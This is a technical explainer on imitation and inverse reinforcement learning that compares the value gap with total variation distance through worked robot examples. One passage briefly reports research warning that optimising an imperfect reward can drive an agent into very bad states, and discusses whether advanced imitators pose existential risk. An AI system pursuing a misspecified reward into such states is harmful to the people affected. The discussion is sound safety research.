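# Value gap and total variation distance: two measures of success in imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

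## Imitation learning, policies and state-action distributions

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a driver, a surgeon working through a robotic arm, or another computer program. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues note in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that people can often describe the behaviour they want but still struggle to write a numerical reward that captures it. One early success was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University driving system of the late 1980s that steered from camera images using a neural network with one hidden layer of five units (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018). The same framework now covers language models,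 which learn from text written by people or other models.

One way to judge whether a learner has successfully imitated an expert is the value gap, which is the expert's score on a task minus the learner's. Another is to compare how likely each is to take each action in each situation, usually with the total variation distance. Even in a task with only three moves, a learner can have a value gap of zero and the largest possible total variation distance.

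### A delivery robot with two routes

A robot starts each morning at a depot with one parcel. It can turn left or right, and both streets lead to the customer. On either street, traffic delays it one time in ten. The robot has three moves each day: one to turn, one to drive on, and one to hand over the parcel if it has reached the customer.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

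- The states are the situations the robot can be in: depot, left street, right street, customer.
- The actions are what it can do: turn left, turn right, drive on, hand over.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. Driving on from either street leads to the customer with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.1.
- The horizon H is the number of steps in one run, or episode. Here H = 3.
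- The reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each state. Handing over the parcel at the customer's door earns 1, and everything else earns 0.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A second assumption is that each episode starts afresh, so the robot is back at the depot every morning whatever happened the day before. This suits a simulator better than it suits, say, a salesperson's dealings with a client.

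A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state, and it may change from step to step. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and step. In this example, the expert always turns left at the depot and the learner always turns right. A third robot, included for comparison, turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. All three keep driving on the street and hand over the parcel at the door.

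Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from first step to last. The expert has two possible trajectories. In one it turns left, drives on and delivers, with probability 0.9. In the other it turns left, gets stuck, and is still on the left street when the day ends, with probability 0.1. Together these probabilities make up the expert's trajectory distribution. For any Markovian policy π, the probability of a trajectory τ is a product of simple factors:

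$$P^{\pi}(\tau)=\rho(s_1)\,\pi_1(a_1\mid s_1)\prod_{h=2}^{H}P(s_h\mid s_{h-1},a_{h-1})\,\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)$$

Here ρ is the distribution of the starting state, P gives the transition probabilities, and s and a are the state and action at each step. The expert and the learner act in the same environment, so they share ρ and P and differ only in the factors π. Any difference between their trajectory distributions therefore starts with a difference in how they choose actions, though a single different choice can lead to a very different trajectory.

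The return is the sum of rewards over one episode, and the value J of a policy is its average return. The expert earns 1 on nine days out of ten and 0 on the tenth, so its value is 0.9.

An episode with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 can have a return of up to H. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this the dense-reward setting and distinguish it from tasks whose return never exceeds a fixed limit R, however long the episode. The delivery robot's task is of the second kind, because its return for a day is at most 1. So is a mathematics problem that a language model solves in thousands of small steps and that receives a single mark, right or wrong. Every step counts equally here, because the discount factor below 1 that textbooks often apply to later rewards is unnecessary with a fixed horizon.

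The occupancy measure of a policy is the probability of each state-action pair at each step when the policy runs. The three robots have the following occupancy measures.

| Step | State and action | Expert (always left) | Learner (always right) | 70/30 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot, turn left | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | Depot, turn right | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Left street, drive on | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
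| 2 | Right street, drive on | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Customer, hand over | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Left street, drive on | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Right street, drive on | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The entries for each step add up to 1. The occupancy measure holds less than the trajectory distribution, because it records how often each pair occurs at each step and drops the links between steps. For computing a value it is enough. Writing d for the occupancy measure and r for the reward,

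$$J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$$

so one multiplies each entry in a column by its reward and adds up. Only one row of the table carries any reward, and it reads 0.9 in all three columns. All three robots have the value 0.9.

### Learning when the reward is hidden

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would try actions, receive rewards, and adjust. An imitator sees no rewards. It has N demonstrations, each a trajectory of the expert's states and actions, and the usual goal is still to do about as well as the expert on the unseen reward. The expert need not be good. Foster and colleagues stress that the expert in their theory is an arbitrary policy, so matching it may be a modest standard.

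The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. After twenty recorded mornings, the data contain twenty left turns at the depot and many examples of driving along the left street, but none from the right street. If a small error in the fitted policy sends the robot right, it has no examples to follow there, and in longer tasks such errors can compound.

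Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's choices, and then usually trains a policy on it. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward function and finding the policy that earns the most reward under it, until the process converges. Finding that policy requires either trying policies out, in the world or in a simulator, or calculating what they would do from known transition probabilities.

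A learner may also be able to question the expert during training. The best-known algorithm that does this, DAgger, runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. If a robot strayed into the right-hand street, the data would then include the expert's advice for that street.

These methods differ in what they need, and the theory treats that as a separate matter from the choice of algorithm. Rajaraman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access:

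- Demonstrations only: the learner gets N trajectories and must produce a policy from them without further contact with the task or the expert.
- Environment access: the learner also knows the transition probabilities. In practice a good simulator comes close to this.
- Expert queries: the learner runs through the task for N episodes and can ask the expert for the right action in the states it visits.

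Behavioural cloning needs only demonstrations, whereas inverse reinforcement learning normally also needs access to the environment. But an algorithm can use knowledge of the environment without inferring a reward. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for known transitions, for example, copies the expert wherever the data show what the expert did, and uses the transition probabilities to choose actions elsewhere.

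Querying an expert is hardest when the expert is a person, who has to label the machine's mistakes, and much easier when the expert is a program. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between learning from demonstrations and learning by query to language models. Supervised fine-tuning is learning from demonstrations, because the model trains on finished texts, while on-policy distillation is learning by query, because a teacher model gives feedback on what a student model has written.

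### Three things that matching the expert can mean

The definition of imitation doesn't specify how closely the learner must match the expert. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out that the exact path matters in some tasks, while in others a different path to a similar result is enough. They also distinguish how an expert acts from why. Theorists use separate quantities to measure these different kinds of match. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) list the gap in performance under an unknown test reward, the divergence between trajectory distributions, and the error in the estimated reward. These measure how closely the learner matches the expert's return, behavior and reward function, respectively.

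The expert that always turns left and the learner that always turns right both have the value 0.9, so the value gap is zero and the imitation is perfect by that measure. But the two robots have no trajectory in common, because the expert turns left every day and the learner turns right. The total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is therefore 1, the largest possible. Someone who checks only the deliveries would not detect this difference, even with more training data.

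The total variation distance between the two robots' state-action distributions also depends on the step. At step 3, both robots are at the customer's door nine times in ten, and the distance is only 0.1. Someone watching only at the door would think the learner imitates the expert well.

Conversely, a learner with the same trajectory distribution as the expert also has the same value as the expert, under this reward function and any other defined on states and actions.

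Recovering the reward is a different problem, and harder in one respect, because several reward functions can explain the same behavior. The expert's left turns fit a reward of 1 for delivery, but they also fit a reward of 0 for everything, under which no choice is better than another. They even fit a reward of 0.5 for driving along the left street and 0 for delivery, and a robot trained on that reward would gain nothing by delivering the parcel. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls the problem ill-posed for this reason, and algorithms add another rule to choose among the candidates.

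Richer data reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. Suppose the expert chooses partly at random, with probabilities that reflect how good each action is, and the learner knows the transition probabilities. Even then, the demonstrations determine the reward only up to what *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls a state-dependent potential. A potential is like a deposit. The robot collects half a point on entering the left street and gives it back on leaving, or at the end of the day if it is still there. The total for every possible day stays the same, so no number of demonstrations can show whether the deposit exists.

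Ng and Russell, who set out the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 2000, wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward it can use to act successfully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes both motives. Inferring the reward helps the agent most when conditions change. If roadworks close the left street, a robot that copies the expert's policy still turns left, while one that has inferred the goal "deliver the parcel" and has an up-to-date map goes right. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives a similar example of a car crossing a city. A policy that only reproduces memorised turns fails at a junction the expert never visited, but one based on a learned preference for fast roads with few stop signs can still find a way. Someone who only wants the job done under present conditions doesn't need the true reward,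 because a learner can match the expert's performance even when its inferred reward is wrong.

The choice between return and behaviour matters most to people who rely on an imitator without watching it. Comparing returns misses any difference in behaviour that the reward function doesn't score. Suppose the expert turned left because the right street runs past a school. The reward doesn't account for the school, so the learner that turns right still gets a perfect score. Adding half a point for using the left street at step 2 would raise the expert's value to 1.4 and leave the learner's at 0.9, but only someone who had already thought of the school would add it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) starts from the view that people who run an imitator probably want events to unfold much as they would have under the demonstrator. Its main theorem therefore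 gives an upper bound on the imitator's probability of causing any event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator.

Omissions from a reward can do more harm when a system optimises it hard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, warn that a reward which only rarely departs from the designers' wishes can still lead an agent into very bad states. This is a reason to want a system to behave like a trusted expert, and some researchers rely heavily on that likeness for safety. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject a series of published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival. But a system that behaves like the expert also copies the expert's habits and mistakes. If the expert turned left only out of habit, a test of behaviour fails a robot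 that goes another way and delivers just as well.

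## The value gap: earning the same return as the expert

The value gap is the expert's value minus the learner's, with both computed under the same reward function r:

$$\Delta_r(\pi)=J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)$$

If the expert delivery robot earns 0.9 and a learner that sometimes forgets to hand over the parcel earns 0.6, the gap is 0.3. If the expert were the forgetful one, the gap would be −0.3. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) call this signed difference the "imitation gap" and treat closing it as the point of imitation learning. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) minimise its absolute value instead, so a learner that earns 0.3 more than the expert is as bad as one that earns 0.3 less. That makes sense only when the expert's level is the target, as when a chess program has to play like a club player.

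The learner's policy depends on which demonstrations the expert gave, so the gap varies from one dataset to the next. Some theorems bound the average gap over datasets, while others guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, the gap for the learner's own dataset is below ε. Suppose one dataset in twenty produces a robot that never delivers, and the other nineteen produce robots as good as the expert. The average gap is 0.045, but a company that trains a single robot gets a gap of either 0 or 0.9. A small average limits the chance of a large gap when the gap can never be negative. Otherwise, datasets where the learner outperforms the expert may offset those where it fails, so even an average of zero is compatible with a robot that fails.

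When the reward is also uncertain, one can take the largest gap over a class of possible rewards, called the worst-case value gap. The expert that always turns left and the learner that always turns right have a gap of 0 under the delivery reward, but their worst-case gap over all rewards between 0 and 1 per step is 2.1 out of a possible 3. A reward that reaches this maximum gives 1 for turning left at the first step, 1 for driving along the left street at the second, and 1 for still being stuck there at the third, which happens one day in ten. Under this reward the expert earns 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1 on average, and the learner earns 0. The maximum equals the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures, added up over the steps. The signed and absolute forms give the same worst case over this class, because replacing r with 1−r reverses the sign of every gap. A learner can therefore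 beat the expert in the worst case only if some of the rewards are ruled out in advance.

The meaning of a value gap also depends on the scale of the reward. If each step can earn up to 1, a gap of 1 over an episode of 1,000 steps is a loss of 0.1% of the maximum. If the whole episode earns a single reward of 0 or 1, the same gap means that the expert always succeeds and the learner always fails. Swamy and colleagues let rewards run from −1 to 1 per step, so halving their gaps makes them comparable with gaps on a scale from 0 to 1. Sriraman and colleagues' bound for an expert that randomises depends on R², where R is the largest possible return, but they note that a much smaller quantity could replace R² when the expert is nearly deterministic.

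Dividing the learner's return by the expert's removes the unit, but the ratio depends on another arbitrary choice, the reward's zero point. A learner that earns 0.6 against the expert's 0.9 reaches 67% of expert performance. Adding 1 to the reward at each of the three steps raises the returns to 3.6 and 3.9 and the ratio to 92%, while the gap remains 0.3.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to close the gap without knowing the reward. Their main example was highway driving. An engineer can list what matters there, such as collisions, the choice of lane and the distance to the next car, but can't say how much each should count. They therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The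 value of a policy then splits into two factors:

$$r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\phi(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, the average total of each feature over an episode. (Abbeel and Ng let episodes run forever and discount later steps, but the argument is the same with a fixed horizon.) Suppose the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for every allowed weight vector,

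$$|J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)|=|w\cdot(\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi))|\le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because the Euclidean length of w is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The learner only has to match k averages, which can be estimated from the demonstrations, so it doesn't need to find w.

To match them, the algorithm builds up a list of policies:

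1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, a guess at what the expert might be maximising, and step 4 is ordinary reinforcement learning.

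Suppose a cleaning robot has ten minutes every evening. Each minute, it cleans the kitchen, cleans the hall or waits on its dock. The state records only the time. The two features count minutes in the kitchen and minutes in the hall. The expert cleans the kitchen for four minutes, waits for two, and cleans the hall for four, so its feature expectations are (4, 4). The algorithm starts from a policy that stays in the kitchen.

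| Round | Weights (kitchen, hall) | Expert's margin | Best policy for these weights | Its feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | Kitchen all evening (chosen arbitrarily) | (10, 0) |
| 1 | (−0.83, 0.55) | 7.21 | Hall all evening | (0, 10) |
| 2 | (−0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | Dock all evening | (0, 0) |
| 3 | any | 0 | Stop | |

In round 2, the expert beats both earlier policies only under weights that give all cleaning a negative reward, because the expert rests for two minutes and they never rest. The best policy for those weights doesn't clean at all. Once that policy is added, the expert doesn't beat all three policies under any weights, so the algorithm stops.

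For each possible reward, at least one policy on the list now does about as well as the expert, but different rewards may need different policies. Abbeel and Ng suggest that either the designer inspects the policies and chooses one, or the robot mixes them by drawing one at random at the start of each episode and keeping to it. Here, probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give exactly (4, 4). The robot cleans only the kitchen on 40% of evenings, cleans only the hall on another 40%, and does nothing on the remaining 20%. Its value gap is zero for every weight vector, yet it never cleans both rooms in one evening, as the expert does. A robot that drew afresh every minute with the same probabilities would nearly always visit both rooms, but it would also match (4, 4), so feature expectations can't distinguish between the two robots.

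Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows roughly as k log k, and that enough demonstrations for a gap of at most ε, with probability 1−δ, are

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

where γ is the discount factor. The number of states doesn't appear. With three features, 95% confidence and a gap of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula asks for about 2,900 demonstrations. In practice far fewer can be enough. On a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features, a handful of demonstrations brought the algorithm close to the expert, while three methods that copied actions directly needed many more or never got there. But the grid's reward was an exact weighted sum of the features, and Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy on the list, which only someone who knows the true reward can pick out.

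In Abbeel and Ng's second experiment, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies visibly reproduced every style. Nobody had written down a reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng couldn't report a value gap and compared feature expectations instead. The policy learned from the car-hitting style was in collision 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the driver, but it spent only 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with 47% for the driver.

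### Doing better than the expert

A bound on the absolute gap also limits how much the learner can improve on a poor expert. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire removed this limit by assuming the sign of each feature is known. The designer has to define the features so that more of each is never bad, which makes the weights non-negative. The weights also add up to 1.

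Syed and Schapire describe learning as a game in which the learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert. The value of the game is

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,\big]$$

This value can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent moves first. The learner then sees the weights and can choose the best policy for them, which earns at least as much as the expert. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* reads Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a game too, in which either some weights separate the expert from every available policy, or there is a mixture of policies that no weights can separate from the expert.

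The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy lags behind the expert. At the end it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the signed value gap is at most ε − v* with high probability, so when v* is larger than ε, the learner does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

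The cleaning expert wastes two of its ten minutes every evening. If cleaning either room never lowers the reward, the learner does best by spending five minutes in each, with feature expectations of (5, 5). That beats the expert's (4, 4) by exactly 1 for every allowed weight vector, so v* = 1 and the signed gap is −1. But if the expert was resting the battery, and each minute of cleaning carries a small hidden penalty, the sign assumption is wrong and the learner may do worse than the expert. When a feature's sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the game's value falls to zero and the algorithm imitates the expert again.

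They tested the method in a small driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method matched that rate exactly, while the new method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, hit cars on purpose and kept leaving the road. The new method learned from this expert's demonstrations to drive at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road, but it produced the same figures with no expert. The improvement over the bad driver came from the designer's choice of features, and the demonstrations appear to have added nothing.

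### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Both algorithms try out rewards along the way, but neither depends on their being right. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell wanted to recover the reward itself, and they characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. The conditions are linear inequalities, which require the expert's action in each state to lead to at least as much reward as any alternative. If two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. Any constant reward, including zero, also satisfies them, and *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes constant rewards as a stock example in the literature.

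A reward that explains the expert's behavior may therefore be useless for training a learner. If an algorithm returns the zero reward for the cleaning robot, a learner that stays on the dock all evening has a value gap of zero under that reward. Under true weights of one half for each room, its gap is 4, the expert's entire return. To avoid such rewards, Ng and Russell chose the one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the others. Abbeel and Ng's margin is a version of the same idea.

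Experts that randomise cause a different problem. Suppose the demonstrations came from the delivery robot that turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If its policy is optimal, the two streets must be equally good, or it would earn more by always choosing the better one. But every Markov decision process also has a deterministic optimal policy, and a standard solver may well return "always left", which has the same value as the expert's policy but never turns right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain that maximum entropy methods add a bonus for randomness, which gives each reward a single best policy that also randomises.

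The value gap one infers depends on how the expert is assumed to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three common assumptions: that the expert is optimal, or that it favors better actions with probabilities that depend on their value, according to one of two rules. Under all three, even exact knowledge of the expert's policy doesn't identify the reward. If the robot that turns left 70% of the time and right 30% is optimal, the streets are equally good, and a learner that always turns right has a gap of zero. If the robot instead follows a softmax rule, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of value divided by a temperature β, the left street must be worth β ln(0.7/0.3) more, about 0.85β, and the same learner has a gap of 0.59β. Both assumptions fit the same demonstrations,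 and more demonstrations wouldn't show which is right.

Once we assume the softmax model, though, the remaining ambiguity about the reward does not affect the value gap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, with fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, every bounded reward that solves the model's equations gives the same difference in value between any two policies. One such reward is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. Someone comparing policies in the same environment therefore doesn't need to know which of these rewards the expert really had.

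### Measuring how well a reward has been recovered

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir gave the example of preference elicitation, which aims to find out what a person values. A policy that earns as much as that person is of little use for this, so preference elicitation needs a measure of how close the recovered reward is to the true one.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that comparing the two reward functions number by number doesn't work. A reward of 0.01 per minute in the kitchen is numerically close to a reward of 0.01 per minute in the hall, but they make opposite policies optimal. Raising the kitchen reward from 0.01 to 1 changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change which policy is better.

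More useful measures track how much return someone would lose by acting on the wrong reward. The simplest is the loss, under the true reward, of the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which standardises the rewards to remove differences in scale and potentials (the deposits that a robot gets back). As the EPIC distance shrinks to zero, so does an upper bound on this loss. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a later distance, STARC, is small exactly when the worst-case loss is low, and that any other distance with this property agrees with it up to constant factors. The best-supported measures of error in a reward are therefore tied to returns.

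Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, so some researchers compare sets of rewards. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) matches rewards in the recovered set with rewards in the true set and measures how much their value functions differ, averaged over the states that a policy visits. It also shows that two problems can be at distance 0 by an earlier measure and at distance 1 by its own, so results for one measure don't carry over to the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the largest loss that the optimal expert would suffer under any recovered reward. If that loss is zero, every recovered reward is one that the optimal expert could have had. The measure doesn't test whether the recovered set includes all such rewards, so a set containing only the zero reward would pass, and a separate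 rule is needed to exclude trivial answers.

Another approach is to pick one reward from the set by convention and measure the distance to it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses the reward with the smallest average square. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume the reward is a weighted sum of features and count an error in the weights more heavily the more it would affect the fit to the expert's behaviour. This squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The measure ignores errors that leave the behaviour unchanged, though they could matter a lot in another environment. Richer data can reduce these errors. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolve the ambiguity for experts with an entropy bonus.

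### When equal return is enough

The argument for judging an imitator by its value gap assumes that the expert is only a means to getting a task done, that a reward function captures the task, and that only the average return matters.

A delivery company would naturally treat the expert as a means to a high return, so Abbeel and Ng's reasons for learning a reward apply. They call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This view of the expert fits their own driving experiment less well, because the experiment aimed to reproduce a particular person's style, and a learner that drove better than the aggressive driver would have failed. The view also fits poorly when the expert knows something that the features leave out. For example, an expert that waits two minutes to rest a battery looks wasteful in a model with two features, and the learner in Syed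 and Schapire's game removes the wait.

Reinforcement learning has a working assumption that a reward can capture the task, but this fails in some ordinary cases. DeepMind (2021) distinguishes three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. The underlying paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, gives methods that design a suitable reward or determine that none exists. The cleaning robot can face a task for which none exists. Suppose its owner wants both rooms cleaned every evening, in either order, and the robot has four possible schedules: kitchen then hall, hall then kitchen, kitchen throughout, and hall throughout. In the two mixed schedules, it changes rooms after five minutes. If the reward depends only on the minute and the room, the two mixed schedules earn the same total as the two single-room schedules, because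 each pair covers both rooms at every minute. No such reward can therefore rank both mixed schedules above both single-room ones. The designer can solve this by adding a record of the rooms already cleaned to the state, but has to notice the problem first.

Even under the right reward, two policies with the same average return can have different returns from one evening to the next. Under equal weights, the cleaning expert earns 4 every evening, while the mixture that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returned earns 5 on four evenings out of five and 0 on the fifth. A company that runs a thousand of these robots and charges by the minute would see almost no difference between the expert and the mixture, but a household with one robot would find both rooms untouched about six times a month. Some newer methods therefore match the whole distribution of returns, among them Lazzati and Metelli's return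 distribution matching and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

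## Total variation distance: behaving as the expert behaves

We can't tell from a robot's average return whether it leaves both rooms untouched on a given evening. Total variation distance (TV) instead compares the probabilities of the expert's and the learner's behaviour, whatever the reward.

Suppose the expert cleaning robot starts its evening in the kitchen with probability 0.5, in the hall with probability 0.3, and on the dock with probability 0.2. For the learner, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The TV between two distributions P and Q has three equivalent definitions:

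$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|=\max_{B}|P(B)-Q(B)|=\min_{\text{couplings}}\Pr[X\neq Y]$$

The sum is the easiest to compute. The probabilities differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, and half of that is 0.2. The half corrects for double counting, because any probability missing from the kitchen is counted again in the hall or on the dock. Some authors omit the half, so their distance ranges from 0 to 2.

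*Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) defines TV as the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, where an event is any set of outcomes. Here the event with the largest difference is "starts in the kitchen", which has probability 0.5 under the expert and 0.3 under the learner. In general, this event contains every outcome that is more likely under the expert than under the learner.

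The last definition uses a coupling, a way of running both robots on shared random numbers while each keeps its own probabilities. Both robots can start in the kitchen on at most 30% of evenings, in the hall on at most 30%, and on the dock on at most 20%. With the best coupling, they therefore agree on 80% of evenings and disagree on 20%. If they chose independently, they would disagree on 67% of evenings, mostly because each robot's choice is random.

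### Actions, occupancies and whole trajectories

A bound on TV is hard to interpret without knowing which distributions it compares. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the action probabilities in each state, the occupancy measure and the trajectory distribution. The delivery robots from the first section show how much the choice matters.

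| Distributions compared | Always-left expert and always-right learner | Always-left expert and 70/30 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in states the expert visits, at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| Occupancy measures, at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.03 |
| Whole trajectories | 1 | 0.3 |

The top row contains zeros because a learner placed on the left street would drive on, as the expert does. The comparison of actions covers only the expert's states, so it doesn't show that the always-right learner never reaches that street. When the expert is deterministic, the TV between actions is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert's, which is the error rate of an ordinary classifier.

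The occupancy distance at a single step can't exceed the trajectory distance, because every event at one step is also an event in the whole trajectory. The trajectory distance between learner and expert can be much larger than the typical distance between their action distributions in a single state. If a learner picks a deterministic expert's action with probability 0.99 in every state the expert visits, its probability of completing a 100-step episode without deviating is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the trajectory distance is 0.63. Reducing that distance to 0.01 requires an error rate of about one step in 10,000.

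An occupancy measure also contains the policy that produced it, provided the policy is Markovian. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved this for discounted tasks and policies that don't change over time. With a fixed horizon, the corresponding formula is

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{d_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d_h(s,a')}$$

If a robot has probability 0.1 of being on the left street at step 3, and probability 0.1 of both being there and driving on, then it always drives on when it is there. The formula works only for states that the policy visits, because for any other state it divides zero by zero. The always-left expert never reaches the right street, so its occupancy measure is the same whether it would drive on, stop or turn back there.

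Syed and colleagues used this result to replace a mixture of policies with a single policy of the same value. In the cleaning robot example, the mixture from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm picks one place at random and keeps the robot there all evening. The single policy that replaces it picks a new place every minute with the same probabilities. The two have the same occupancy measure, and so the same value under every reward that depends on the minute and the action, but the TV between their trajectory distributions is 0.9998.

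### How memory separates occupancies from trajectories

The smallest example of this effect has two steps. Two crates stand one behind the other in a wide corridor, and a robot passes each on the left or the right, returning to the centre line in between. The expert flips one coin and uses the result for both crates, while the learner flips a separate coin for each.

| Path | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right |
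|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Learner | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

At each crate, both robots go left half the time, so their occupancy measures are identical. But the probability of each of the four paths differs by 1/4 between the robots, so the TV between trajectories is 1/2. This equals the difference in how often they change sides, since the expert never does and the learner does half the time. With ten crates, the occupancy measures would still be identical, but the trajectory TV would be 0.998.

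The discrepancy can arise only if at least one of the policies has memory. If both were Markovian, equal occupancies would mean equal action probabilities in every state they visit, and the product formula would give both the same distribution over trajectories. The expert here is not Markovian, because its choice at the second crate depends on what it did at the first. Adding the side of the previous crate to the state would make the expert Markovian, and the occupancy measures would then differ.

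Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that for any policy with memory there is a Markovian policy with the same occupancy measure, under a mild technical condition that always holds when episodes have a fixed length. A learner can therefore match the occupancies of an expert with memory perfectly without behaving like that expert. In their example, a policy repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. If it repeats the action nine times, the matching policy stops with probability 1/10 at every step. Both repeat the action nine times on average, but one episode in ten under the matching policy ends immediately. (Laroche and colleagues add up visits over the whole episode. If the occupancy measure recorded the step, as it does here, it would distinguish the two policies.)

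Human demonstrators often have this kind of memory. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) describes people who steer a robot around an obstacle and commit to one side. A learner that keeps choosing a side again may waver between the two and hit the obstacle. Memory can also affect the spread of returns. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step task in which no Markovian policy comes close to the expert's return distribution, although some Markovian policy must match the expert's average return.

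### A guarantee for every event

Suppose the TV between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions is at most 0.01. By the definition in terms of events, for every set B of trajectories,

$$|P^{\pi}(B)-P^{\pi_E}(B)|\le 0.01$$

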